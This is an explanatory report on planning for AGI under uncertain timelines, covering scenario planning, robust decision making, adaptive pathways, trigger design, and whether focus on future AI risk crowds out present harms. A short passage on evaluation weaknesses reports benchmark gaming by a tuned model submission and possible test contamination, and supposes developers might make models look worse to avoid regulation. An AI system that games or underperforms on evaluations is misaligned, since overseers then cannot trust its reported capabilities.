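There are good reasons to think that preparation has more effect if AGI comes early. Few people are preparing for that, so each of them matters more, and the danger of AI taking control is probably greater when there has been less time to prevent it. Delaney adds in *What timelines to act on* that the near future is easier to predict, and that someone who prepares for early arrival can switch to later dates if it doesn't happen, while the reverse is much harder. But people and organisations with longer to prepare can build up money, staff and understanding, and some work, such as founding a research field, cannot be rushed at the end.

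MacAskill and Taylor compare full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They estimate that, if people avoid an AI takeover, the future will be 30 to 50 percent more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a very fast transition is more likely to concentrate power in a few hands. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. They think experienced researchers and policymakers can probably achieve that larger reduction and should focus on early arrival, while funders, who need time to spend large sums well, should focus on somewhat later arrival. Work on making the future better in other ways has the most effect if AGI is more than ten years away. They call this a rough research note, and the percentages are judgements about the value of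 whole futures, so the reasoning deserves more weight than the numbers.

Delaney leans slightly towards early arrival and suggests planning around the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which one thinks AGI has a 30 percent chance of arriving. On the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord used, that would be early 2029. This is reasonable as a general attitude but a poor way to choose between particular measures. A government that planned only for 2029 would reject every six-year scheme, including those worth starting in case AGI comes in 2034. Delaney calls the suggestion very simplistic and agrees that in theory one should weigh every possible date.

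Ord wants to consider the whole range of possible arrival dates for transformative AI. Ord's median is 2038, with an 80 percent interval of three to 100 years away. A book takes about five years to plan, publish and have an effect. Ord sees a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have, a much smaller discount than many people in the field seem to apply. Ord suspects that people in the field now do too little to prepare for late arrival, while the rest of the world does too little to prepare for early arrival. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in August 2026, Ord advised governments to hedge against early arrival and also to build the institutions and treaties that may take many years.

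Delaney recommends that people in AI companies and key government posts focus on very early arrival, and high-school students on late arrival, even if they all believe the same forecast. A government includes both ministers with two years left in office and trainees who may run departments in 2045, so it can divide the work between them without agreeing on an arrival date.

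## Planning methods for deep uncertainty, and whether they work

A minister can use the break-even rule to judge whether a measure is worth its cost, but someone must first design the measure and work out what would make it fail. Oil companies, water agencies and flood engineers have used scenario planning, robust decision making and dynamic adaptive policy pathways to do this. Researchers have rarely checked whether organisations that use these methods end up better off.

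### Scenario planning

A scenario team first lists the outside forces that will affect its organisation. It separates the predictable ones, such as the number of people reaching retirement age, from the unpredictable ones, and picks the two or three unpredictable forces that matter most. It then writes a few contrasting futures, each with a believable story of how it came about, and asks how the current strategy would do in each. The team usually leaves out probabilities, because it wants managers to think about situations they would otherwise dismiss.

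Suppose the chief executive of an accountancy firm is considering halving the graduate intake. The main unknowns are how soon AI can do junior work and whether regulators will still require a qualified person to sign the accounts. Halving the intake works well only if AI improves quickly and regulators drop the requirement. If regulators keep it, the firm will run short of qualified people in the 2030s however good the AI is. If AI improves slowly, the firm will run short of juniors almost immediately. Hiring nearly as many graduates as now and training them to check AI's work is tolerable in all four possible futures, although it is not the best choice in the one where halving works well.

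The method owes its reputation to the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s its planners noticed that demand for oil was growing fast, while some exporting countries already earned more than they could usefully spend, so they had little reason to pump more. In September 1972 the planners showed Shell's directors that steady growth with cheap oil would take several miracles at once, according to *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985) by Pierre Wack, who led the work. In October 1973 war broke out in the Middle East and Arab producers cut supplies. By January 1974 the official price had risen from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12. Wack wrote that Shell's managers understood the change sooner than their rivals and slowed their investment in refineries faster.

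The scenarios may have helped Shell less than popular accounts suggest. Those accounts credit them with turning Shell from one of the weakest of the seven big oil companies into one of the strongest, but Michael Jefferson, a former chief economist at Shell, challenged parts of that story in *Shell Scenarios* (2012). Barely a year passed between the presentation and the crisis, too little time to build or cancel much, so any benefit must have come mainly from how Shell reacted afterwards. Wack thought no more than a third of the company's important decision centres were really acting on the scenarios. Shell also bought into Gulf Oil's nuclear reactor business in 1973, a reasonable bet on expensive oil that lost a great deal of money. Nobody knows how Shell would have done without the scenarios, and companies that planned just as carefully and did badly rarely become case studies.

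### Robust decision making

Four scenarios can easily leave out the combination of events that ruins a plan. Researchers at RAND therefore developed robust decision making, which uses a computer to test plans in thousands of possible futures. Participants first list their possible actions, the uncertainties, a model connecting the two, and their measures of success. Analysts run each plan through all the futures, then use a search algorithm to look for the simplest description of the futures in which the plan fails. Participants then revise the plan and test it again.

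One of the largest applications was the Colorado River Basin Study, which the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states began in 2010 and published in 2012. The river supplies nearly 40 million people and about 4.5 million acres of farmland. In 1922 negotiators divided 15 million acre-feet of its water a year among the states, and a 1944 treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 million. (An acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot, and is about 1,230 cubic metres.)

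The analysts combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six levels of demand and two sets of operating rules to make 23,508 futures. Some of the flows came from historical records and evidence of ancient climates, others from climate models. The analysts then used the bureau's own model to simulate the river month by month to 2060. Two of the main tests were whether the upper states passed at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year downstream, averaged over ten years, and whether the surface of Lake Mead, the largest reservoir, stayed above 1,000 feet.

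The river failed these tests in many futures under existing management. For the lower states, the algorithm reduced the failures to the combination of a long-term average flow below 15 million acre-feet and an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 million. The participants could now see which conditions to worry about without agreeing on a climate forecast.

They then designed four packages of measures, such as desalination, reuse of wastewater and conservation on farms. Each year in the simulation, a manager checked the levels of the two main reservoirs and the flow over the previous five years. When these fell below set values, the manager added the next measure, starting with the most cost-effective. In futures with declining supply, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A package that put more weight on the environment cost $4.75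 billion to $5.25 billion but protected the lake less well.

Evan Bloom, then a doctoral student at RAND's graduate school, later varied the values at which the manager acted. Acting earlier prevented more failures but cost more, and no setting was best in every future. Bloom also found that if severe decline was about 30 percent likely, probably none of the packages would be enough, and the states would need something more drastic, such as water markets.

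The Colorado River states and the Bureau of Reclamation then developed the measures that looked useful in most futures. Lake Mead still fell to about 1,040 feet in July 2022, and in November 2025 the states missed a federal deadline for agreeing how to share the river after 2026. The study had helped them agree on what would go wrong, but each state wanted the others to give up the water. Nobody has measured whether the basin is better off than it would have been with ordinary planning.

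The study also had a simulation that all sides already accepted, an advantage that AI planners lack. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, a comparison of methods from water planning, points out that robust decision making assumes broad agreement about how the system works and which results matter, and that changing the model later is difficult and often expensive.

### Adaptive pathways

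Robust decision making gives less guidance on how to arrange measures over time. Planners who use dynamic adaptive policy pathways begin by defining success and identifying the conditions under which the present policy would stop achieving it. They call these conditions an adaptation tipping point. For a flood wall, the tipping point might be a certain rise in sea level. The planners use scenarios only after this step, to estimate when the tipping point might be reached.

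Planners do the same for every alternative and draw a map like that of an underground railway, where each measure is a line that ends at its tipping point and stations mark where they can switch to another measure. In an example from *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, the current policy fails after four years, and planners can then choose among four measures. Two of them last a century in every climate scenario, and one lasts a century in all but one scenario. The fourth lasts only about five years, but it could still be a good choice if it is cheap and planners are likely to learn in that time which climate scenario is occurring. They then choose signposts, which are the developments to watch, and trigger values, which are the levels at which to start the next measure so that it is ready in time.

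England's Environment Agency has used this approach to protect London from tidal floods since 2012. Its Thames Estuary 2100 plan assumes that the sea will rise 90 centimetres by 2100, but the agency can adapt it to a rise of up to 2.7 metres. As the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* explains, staff review indicators such as sea level and the condition of the defences every five years, and update the whole plan every ten. If the sea rises faster than expected, they keep the planned wall heights but do the work sooner.

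One of the plan's limits is on how often the Thames Barrier closes. The barrier is a row of movable gates that closes when a tide threatens to spill over the walls upstream. More frequent closures increase wear and leave less time for maintenance, so the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) sets the limit at an average of 50 a year. Staff use projections of the highest regular tides to estimate when the barrier will reach that limit.

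The barrier closed 50 times in the very wet winter of 2013–14. In its first review, in 2016, the Environment Agency found no trend in closures and left every date unchanged. Because the limit applied to an average, one bad winter did not trigger a project costing billions. The agency also found that it had no data on waves, could not accurately measure the tidal habitat, and had no results on whether local planning was meeting the plan's aims.

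The first full update was more eventful, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

| | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Decide on the barrier's future | By 2050 | By 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | By 2070 | By 2070 |
| Planning time for defences downstream | 5 years | 10–15 years |
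| Options for the barrier | Two favoured | All open |

The Environment Agency brought its decision on the Thames Barrier forward by ten years because it now allows 30 years for planning, approval and construction instead of 20. The date when the new defences must work has not changed. The downstream walls must also still be higher by 2040, but planning for them has to start between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035. The expected cost to 2100 has risen by about half since 2012, to £16.2 billion, partly because the defences are wearing out faster than expected, according to the agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100*.

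Even the new dates may be too late. According to RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that unnamed officials thought the Thames Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, and expected it to be closing 50 times a year by 2035. This is their view, not a change to the plan. But if they are right and the work takes 30 years, the decision is due between 2020 and 2030.

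The Thames plan shows that a public agency can keep an adaptive plan going for 14 years, through several changes of government, and move its deadlines when the evidence changes. It can't yet show that adaptive planning has made London safer or cost less than a fixed plan would have.

### Do the methods improve decisions?

These methods are popular. Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC*, trace 25 years of growing use by the United Nations' climate panel. Their popularity doesn't show that they produce better results, and most research on their effects examines an earlier step, whether planning exercises change what people think.

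Paul Schoemaker ran some of the first experiments, described in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993). Business students estimated several uncertain quantities, giving for each a range they were confident contained the true value. After working with scenarios, they generally gave wider ranges, which is probably an improvement because people's ranges tend to be much too narrow. But anyone can widen a range without knowing more, and the students had no money or career at stake.

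Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015) tested people closer to real decisions in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. Experts at workshops on the future of American freight transport judged possible infrastructure investments before and after considering them in a scenario. Contrary to what the earlier experiments suggested, using several scenarios did not make the experts more or less confident overall. They rated an investment higher if it did well in the scenario they had just used and lower if it did badly. After using several scenarios, they also tended to prefer more flexible investments.

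The change in preference is encouraging, because most advocates of scenario planning hope to promote flexibility. The other result is a warning for workshop organisers, because if one vivid scenario can sway an expert, whoever chooses the scenarios has a lot of influence over the decision. A minister who spends a day on a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2028 may come out favouring whatever worked in that scenario. Neither experiment followed the decisions long enough to find out whether they were good.

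Scenarios may help people think of possibilities while making them worse at judging how likely those possibilities are. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock asked political experts to imagine in detail how various futures might come about. Each future then seemed more likely to them, and the probabilities they gave to a set of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100 percent. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were the most affected.

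Evidence on the computer-based methods is thinner. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* cites a 2015 evaluation by Andrew Parker and colleagues, in which users easily understood the algorithm's descriptions of futures where a plan fails and liked being able to compare trade-offs. This shows that the results are usable, but no study seems to have compared how agencies fared after using robust decision making or adaptive pathways with how similar agencies fared without them.

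The most ambitious study of outcomes is about companies. In *Corporate Foresight and Its Impact on Firm Performance* (2018), René Rohrbeck and Menes Kum compared how much each of 83 large firms needed to look ahead in 2008, given how fast its surroundings were changing, with how well developed its methods were for doing so. They then looked at the firms' financial results in 2015. Firms whose methods matched their needs had 33 percent higher profitability and 200 percent higher growth in market value than average. Firms whose methods fell short did worse than average.

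Rohrbeck and Kum measured foresight in 2008 and performance in 2015, so the later success cannot have paid for the earlier planning. But a common cause, such as good management, could still explain both. Suppose half of all firms are well run and earn 18 percent, while the rest earn 6 percent, for an average of 12. Suppose foresight has no effect, but 80 percent of the well-run firms practise it and only 20 percent of the others do. Firms with foresight would then earn 0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 6 = 15.6 percent, which is 30 percent above the average. This is almost the advantage that Rohrbeck and Kum found.

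Their sample was also small once they divided it into groups, and the period began with a financial crisis that hit some industries much harder than others. Researchers could separate cause from coincidence by helping a random selection of firms or agencies set up foresight teams and following them all for years, but nobody seems to have done this.

### Applying the methods to AI

Sarma and colleagues sort AI policies in a similar way, though they don't run any of these methods. They call a policy robust if it would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a technology quite unlike today's. Their examples are institutional abilities that don't depend on a particular kind of AI: technical experts in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking progress and forums for international coordination. Timeline-contingent policies make sense only for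 some arrival dates. Imposing strict safety requirements now assumes an early arrival, and waiting to see what happens to jobs assumes a late one. Sarma and colleagues ask leaders to state such assumptions openly so that they can check them later.

They also match each kind of policy to a different signal. Safety and security measures should respond to what AI can do, even if only in a laboratory, because a model that helps design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. The government therefore needs access to models before release. Support for research and training should continue regardless of forecasts, since stopping and restarting long programmes is wasteful. Labour policy can respond to measured effects on jobs, wages and productivity.

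The advice on labour works only if job losses build up slowly, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge. A toy version of robust decision making, with invented figures, shows how much this matters. It tests the income-support scheme, which takes six years to build, against 12 futures in which AGI arrives at the start of 2028, 2031, 2035 or 2045 and large job losses follow one, three or eight years later. The government can build the scheme in one go, or build the core in four years and put off the last two years of work. The scheme succeeds if it is ready when the job losses begin.

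| Strategy from the start of 2027 | Ready in time | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Start everything at once | 9 of 12 futures | Losses begin before 2033 |
| Start when AGI arrives | 4 of 12 | Losses follow AGI within three years |
| Build the core now and finish when AGI arrives | 7 of 12 | Losses begin before 2033, or within a year of AGI |
| Build the core now and finish on a sign one year before AGI | 9 of 12 | Losses begin before 2033 |

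The third strategy fails in two more futures than the first, both with a gap of only one year between AGI and the job losses. Starting the final stage a year earlier fixes this. The revised plan does as well as building everything at once, and if AGI comes in 2045, the government puts off most of the spending until 2044. No version of the scheme is ready in the three remaining futures, so the minister would also need something much quicker, such as emergency payments through existing benefits.

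This toy example has two uncertainties and one measure of success. A serious version would need a model of how AI affects hiring, wages and politics, and AI policy has no model that the opposing sides accept the way the Colorado states accepted the bureau's. An official can still use a small table like this one to see which assumption a plan depends on.

### Designing a trigger

The fourth strategy needs a sign that comes before AGI. Sarma and colleagues give two examples of events that should make leaders reconsider a late timeline: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. To work, a trigger also needs a prepared response and someone to carry it out. A trigger for the final stage of the income scheme might look like this.

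| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Share of 1,000 secret office tasks that AI completes without correction, at less than the cost of a worker |
| Threshold | 59 percent in two quarterly tests in a row |
| Owner | The labour ministry's most senior civil servant |
| Action | Within a month, release money already approved, begin hiring staff and report to parliament |
| Lead time | Up to 31 months |

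The lead time is longer than the 24 months of building work. After AI passes the threshold, up to three months may pass before the next test, three more before the confirming test, and another month before the civil servant acts, which brings the total to as much as 31 months.

The lead time also determines the threshold. Suppose the ministry's economists expect large job losses once AI can do 80 percent of the tasks, and the share is rising by eight points a year. The threshold then has to be

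80 − 8 × (31 / 12) ≈ 59 percent.

If progress then doubles to 16 points a year, AI will get from 59 to 80 percent in about 16 months, and the scheme will be 15 months late. To have the scheme ready on time at that speed, the ministry would have to set the threshold at 39 percent. AI might already have passed that threshold by the time officials agreed on it, in which case they should simply start the work.

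The ministry could add a second indicator from the labour market, such as the number of advertisements for junior office jobs. Executives who foresee cuts expect to make them mostly by hiring less, so vacancies should fall before unemployment rises. Letting either indicator trigger the final stage would protect against a test that misses something important, but it would also cause more false alarms.

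### When thresholds pass and nothing happens

Sarma and colleagues point out that AI systems have passed professional examinations and mastered tests whose designers expected them to last for years, without any single milestone leading to a dramatic change in policy. They advise against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses, because the right threshold is hard to choose in advance, people argue about its meaning once AI reaches it, and the best response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

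This history is weaker evidence against triggers than it appears, because hardly anyone had attached an owner, a budget or a prepared action to those milestones. The history does show that an impressive result will not produce a policy by itself, and that a leader who says "we will act when we see real progress" has probably not made a plan.

Arguments over what a threshold means are harder to avoid. If the threshold is a software project lasting several weeks, AI could meet it on one set of projects and fail on another, because it can handle much longer tasks when the results are easy to check. The threshold for AI research is even more open to dispute, because outsiders can't observe whether it has been met, and Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence from METR's study of the company.

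Plans that rely on AI test scores have a weakness that plans based on sea level do not, because AI developers can influence the scores. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick, not the one it released, to a public ranking. They also report that GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option in a well-known test 57 percent of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. These companies had reason to make their models look better, but they would have reason to make them look worse if a high score brought new regulation. Secret tasks and independent testers reduce both problems, but they require money and access to the models.

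AI may also advance faster than plans are reviewed. François Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3 percent on the reasoning test of that name. Sarma and colleagues note that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored roughly 85 percent by February 2026. A ministry using the Thames plan's five-year cycle could have missed the whole rise. Sarma and colleagues think even yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative abilities appear in the late 2020s, and suggest tracking several indicators continuously, as financial traders do. Frequent measurement helps only if institutions can respond quickly enough. Checking the income scheme's indicator every week, for example, would save less than six of its 31 months.

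Finally, a later government may ignore the trigger. In an early application of robust decision making, published in 2000, David Robalino and Robert Lempert simulated a carbon tax that returned to its original level in a recession and a technology subsidy that ended when the technology clearly succeeded or failed. Their simulated legislature always followed these rules, and they did not examine how to make a real legislature follow them.

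A reasonable compromise is to make the cheap first steps automatic and let ministers decide on the expensive ones. When AI passes the threshold, the civil servant could immediately start recruiting and publish the test results. Ministers would have 60 days to release the rest of the money or explain to parliament why not, so the plan could not lapse just because they forgot about it.

### Can planners do without probabilities?

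In 1982, while a British task force spent weeks sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged the combat modellers there to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction. Supporters of robust decision making came to think that the sceptics had asked the wrong question, and that a model that could not predict the war might still have helped the British decide which forces to bring.

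Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that advice based on predictions often undermines trust and leads to worse decisions when the world is complex and changing fast. When a policy is based on a forecast, its opponents can easily attack the date and never discuss the policy. People who disagree about when AGI will arrive may still agree that a government should be able to test AI models, but they may never reach that agreement if planners insist on settling the date first.

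The case against planning without probabilities is that any decision about whether to spend implies something about them. A minister who rejects the £2 billion measure in the break-even example is acting as if the chance of needing it were below about 7 percent, and leaving that figure unstated only makes it harder to question.

Counting futures has a similar problem. In the toy example, starting everything at once succeeded in nine of 12 futures, or 75 percent. If the analyst adds 2055 and 2065 to the possible arrival dates, the same strategy succeeds in 15 of 18, or 83 percent, although nothing about AI has changed. Treating the share of successful futures as a measure of quality gives each future the same weight, so whoever drew up the list has effectively chosen the probabilities. Minimax regret does not count futures, but its answer still depends on which ones are on the list.

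In practice, many users of robust decision making bring in probabilities, but only at the end. In Bloom's analysis of the Colorado, the analysts first found the futures in which every package failed, then asked how likely those futures would have to be before the states needed something more drastic. The answer was 30 percent. This is the break-even rule applied to a question that thousands of simulations have made more precise. State officials still had to judge whether severe decline was more or less likely than 30 percent, but they no longer needed a forecast of the whole climate.

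A minister planning for AGI can work in the same order, first finding out what would make the income scheme fail. In the toy example, it fails if job losses come before 2033 or if the gap after AGI arrives is too short. The minister can then ask forecasters about those two things instead of when AGI will arrive.

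## Whether attention to future AI risks displaces present concerns

Civil servants studying how an income-support scheme might fail in 2033 cannot also be investigating software that wrongly refuses people benefits today. All preparation uses time and money that could go to other work, but some critics go further and say that talk of AGI draws so much attention and money that governments neglect the harm AI is already doing. Their argument has four premises.

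1. Attention and money for dealing with AI are limited.
2. Speculative risks from future AI attract a disproportionate share of both.
3. Governments and researchers therefore neglect present harms such as discrimination, fraud and job loss.
4. AI companies gain from this, because warnings about future machines make their products sound powerful and draw scrutiny away from what they sell now.

A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, gave the best-known short version of the argument that future AI risks distract from present ones: "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee said fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe. Salvaggio warns that "when policymakers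 buy the hype, the public pays for it", and gives the example of experts who accept rising energy use now in the hope that AGI will solve climate change later. Silva and Serena Oduro argue in *Whose Safety?* (2026) that the AI safety movement has pulled political attention away from harm to Black people in particular.

Some people who fear extinction openly rank future risks above present ones. Silva quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

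The third premise doesn't follow from the first two alone, because it also requires that the attention and money would otherwise have gone to present harms. For example, if a donor worried about extinction would otherwise have funded a telescope, their donation to reduce that risk takes no money from helping people harmed by biased software.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about AI catastrophe makes people less concerned about AI's present harms. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, recruited through the online research website Prolific.

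Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about AI's existential threats, another only about its immediate dangers and the third only about its benefits. A fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be.

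The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing multiple hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 Americans) | Study 2 (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | Study 3 (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
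| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines increased people's concern about existential risk, mostly without reducing their concern about present harms. The exception was a 0.42-point fall in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3. The published p-value implies a margin of error in Study 3 from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a small displacement effect is still possible, but one as large as Study 2's is unlikely among Americans.

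In every group of Study 3, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if existential harm includes human extinction. Participants can also give every danger the highest rating, whereas a finance ministry has to choose between dangers when it sets a budget.

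These experiments therefore can't show how legislators divide their time, how departments divide their money or which stories editors run. They also measured reactions to a few minutes' reading, whereas the displacement argument is about years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether agenda-setting and funding are affected.

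Campaigners who want governments to prepare for AGI may have reason to talk more about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They also say that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public involvement.

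### Worry and attention during Covid-19

The first premise draws on what psychologists call the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which Elke Weber applied to climate change. It holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when one threat worries them more, others worry them less. Early evidence came from the 2008 recession, when concern about the climate fell. Covid-19 was a much bigger test, because a frightening new threat reached almost everyone within weeks.

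Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. The average answer to the fourth, about the danger to respondents' own families, fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Fifty-five percent chose climate change as the bigger future threat to the world, and 33 percent chose Covid-19. Climate protests and the Australian wildfires happened between the two surveys and could have hidden some displacement, although people who had heard of them did not change their views more than others.

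People did talk less about climate change. Evensen and colleagues also found that the share of location-tagged British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 to 0.064 percent. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, used data on every link that Americans shared on Facebook. Links about climate change made up a median of 0.25 percent of each day's total before late March 2020 and 0.05 percent over the following months. The absolute number also fell, so an increase in posts about the virus cannot fully explain the decline. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn during record wildfires, most strongly in the western states. News outlets may have published fewer climate stories, leaving people with less to share.

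*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) measured both worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China. As concern about Covid-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. The review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed, but the evidence that attention is limited is stronger.

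Ministers and legislators act on the issues that reach them, and a worry about AI that they never get round to has little effect. So the displacement argument's first premise is probably right about attention, even though Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of displaced concern. But during Covid-19 the immediate threat crowded out the distant one, the opposite of what the argument predicts. If AI works the same way, a wave of AI-assisted fraud is more likely to push AGI off a cabinet's agenda than the reverse.

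### Evidence on agendas and money

Few people have counted how institutions divide their attention between present and future AI harms. The available counts mostly show that present harms get more attention.

| Measure | Future or extreme risks | Present harms |
|---|---|---|
| US state bills on private-sector AI, 2025 | Frontier models 2.9%, AI safety 5.4% | High-risk decisions 11.7%, employment 9.6%, health 8.8% |
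| News articles in 27 countries, 2022–2024 | Existential risks 7% | Societal risks 51% |
| Papers at ten AI conferences, 2025 | Safety 6.4% | Ethics slightly less |

The bill counts come from *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), which tracked 210 bills in 42 states. It excluded changes to criminal law, as well as bills on elections and housing, so the full share for present harms is probably larger. The news figures come from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which used a language model to extract negative effects of AI from English-language articles.

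State legislatures continued in the same direction in 2026. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted 109 new AI laws by July 1. Fourteen were about companion chatbots, and at least six restricted health insurers' use of AI. Only Illinois was about to join California and New York in regulating the developers of the most advanced models.

Efforts to address one present harm, algorithmic discrimination, have lost ground. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad state laws against it, including Colorado's 2024 law, which legislators cut back heavily. Attention to AGI is not an obvious cause. Gluck and colleagues report that industry and free-market groups opposed laws like Colorado's as a threat to innovation, and Brennen thinks federal pressure on the states steered them towards child safety and data centres, which are also present concerns.

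ETO's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examined 147 AI-related enactments from January 2020 to March 2025. Most of them ordered studies, supported research or brought people together, and very few placed concrete demands on AI systems. Because Congress made few binding rules about either present harms or future risks, it is hard to say that attention to future risks displaced rules on present harms.

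Evidence from hearings is more anecdotal. *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023), from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, covered 28 hearings and found that members moved during the year from proposing a new federal agency to examining specific harms. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reports that members raised sensitive data in chatbots, fake pornography and fears of destruction at a single House roundtable in April 2026.

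The best evidence for displacement is about research. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the total and overtook ethics papers, which stayed between 5 and 7 percent. Eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. But the conferences nearly tripled in size, so the number of ethics papers at least doubled. Ethics research seems to have grown alongside safety research, although it might have grown faster without the competition.

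Silva also points to the frameworks in which AI companies say what would make them hold back a model. Most set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not for racial discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions. This gap matters because a threshold gives a company a reason to build a test. But the gap doesn't show that companies would have tested for discrimination if nobody had worried about catastrophe.

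Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how much governments, companies and donors spend on present and future AI harms, or how the split has changed. Without one, people on both sides are guessing about whether attention to future risks takes money away from present concerns.

The fourth premise, that companies gain, has some support. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) found that participants in a series of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024 overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law on catastrophic risks, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*. But it had opposed similar laws before, which would be odd if it profited from attention to such risks. It may have come to prefer one predictable rule to many. In any case, a company could benefit from talk of AGI without that talk taking anything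 away from the victims of present harms.

### Whether later harms count for less

People also disagree about how much a future harm should count, so better data would not settle the whole dispute. Pure time preference means giving a harm less weight only because it will happen later. It differs from discounting a harm because it may never happen, or because those affected will be richer and better able to bear it.

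In 1928 the economist Frank Ramsey called pure time preference, or valuing welfare less just because it comes later, "ethically indefensible". Many philosophers agree that a person's suffering matters equally whatever the year. Kenneth Arrow replied that the living cannot be morally obliged to make unlimited sacrifices, which they might be if every future generation counted in full. In climate economics, Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government discounted future welfare by 0.1 percent a year, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, while William Nordhaus used 1.5 percent to match how people save and invest.

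At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, one death today counts as much as about 145 deaths in 500 years. The choice of rate therefore matters a great deal to someone whose main reason for preventing extinction is to avoid the loss of all later generations.

Pure time preference matters much less for harms that AGI might do in the 2030s than for more distant harms. Suppose that AI fraud will certainly cost people £1 billion this year, that there is a 20 percent chance of a £10 billion wave of fraud in ten years, and that a government can afford to prevent only one of them. The expected later loss is £2 billion. Discounted at a pure time preference of 2 percent a year, it counts as £1.64 billion, which is still more than the present loss. The rate would have to exceed 7 percent to reverse the order. If the chance of the later wave were 5 percent, preventing the present fraud would take priority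 even at a rate of zero.

Most critics of AGI preparation dispute how likely future harms are. They call the risk hypothetical or speculative, and few say that a death in 2036 matters less than one in 2026. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments seem to have reasoned similarly, since they rated existential harm as less likely than present harms but about equal in impact.

Silva's objection is different, and would apply even if everyone agreed on the probabilities. Silva objects that if only threats to all of humanity count as catastrophes, no harm to one group can qualify, however severe it is. A minister can accept this and still prepare for AGI, but would need to ask who bears each loss as well as how large it is. A poor household that loses a month's benefits to a software error may suffer more than a rich one that loses ten times as much.

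### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan against special measures for superintelligence

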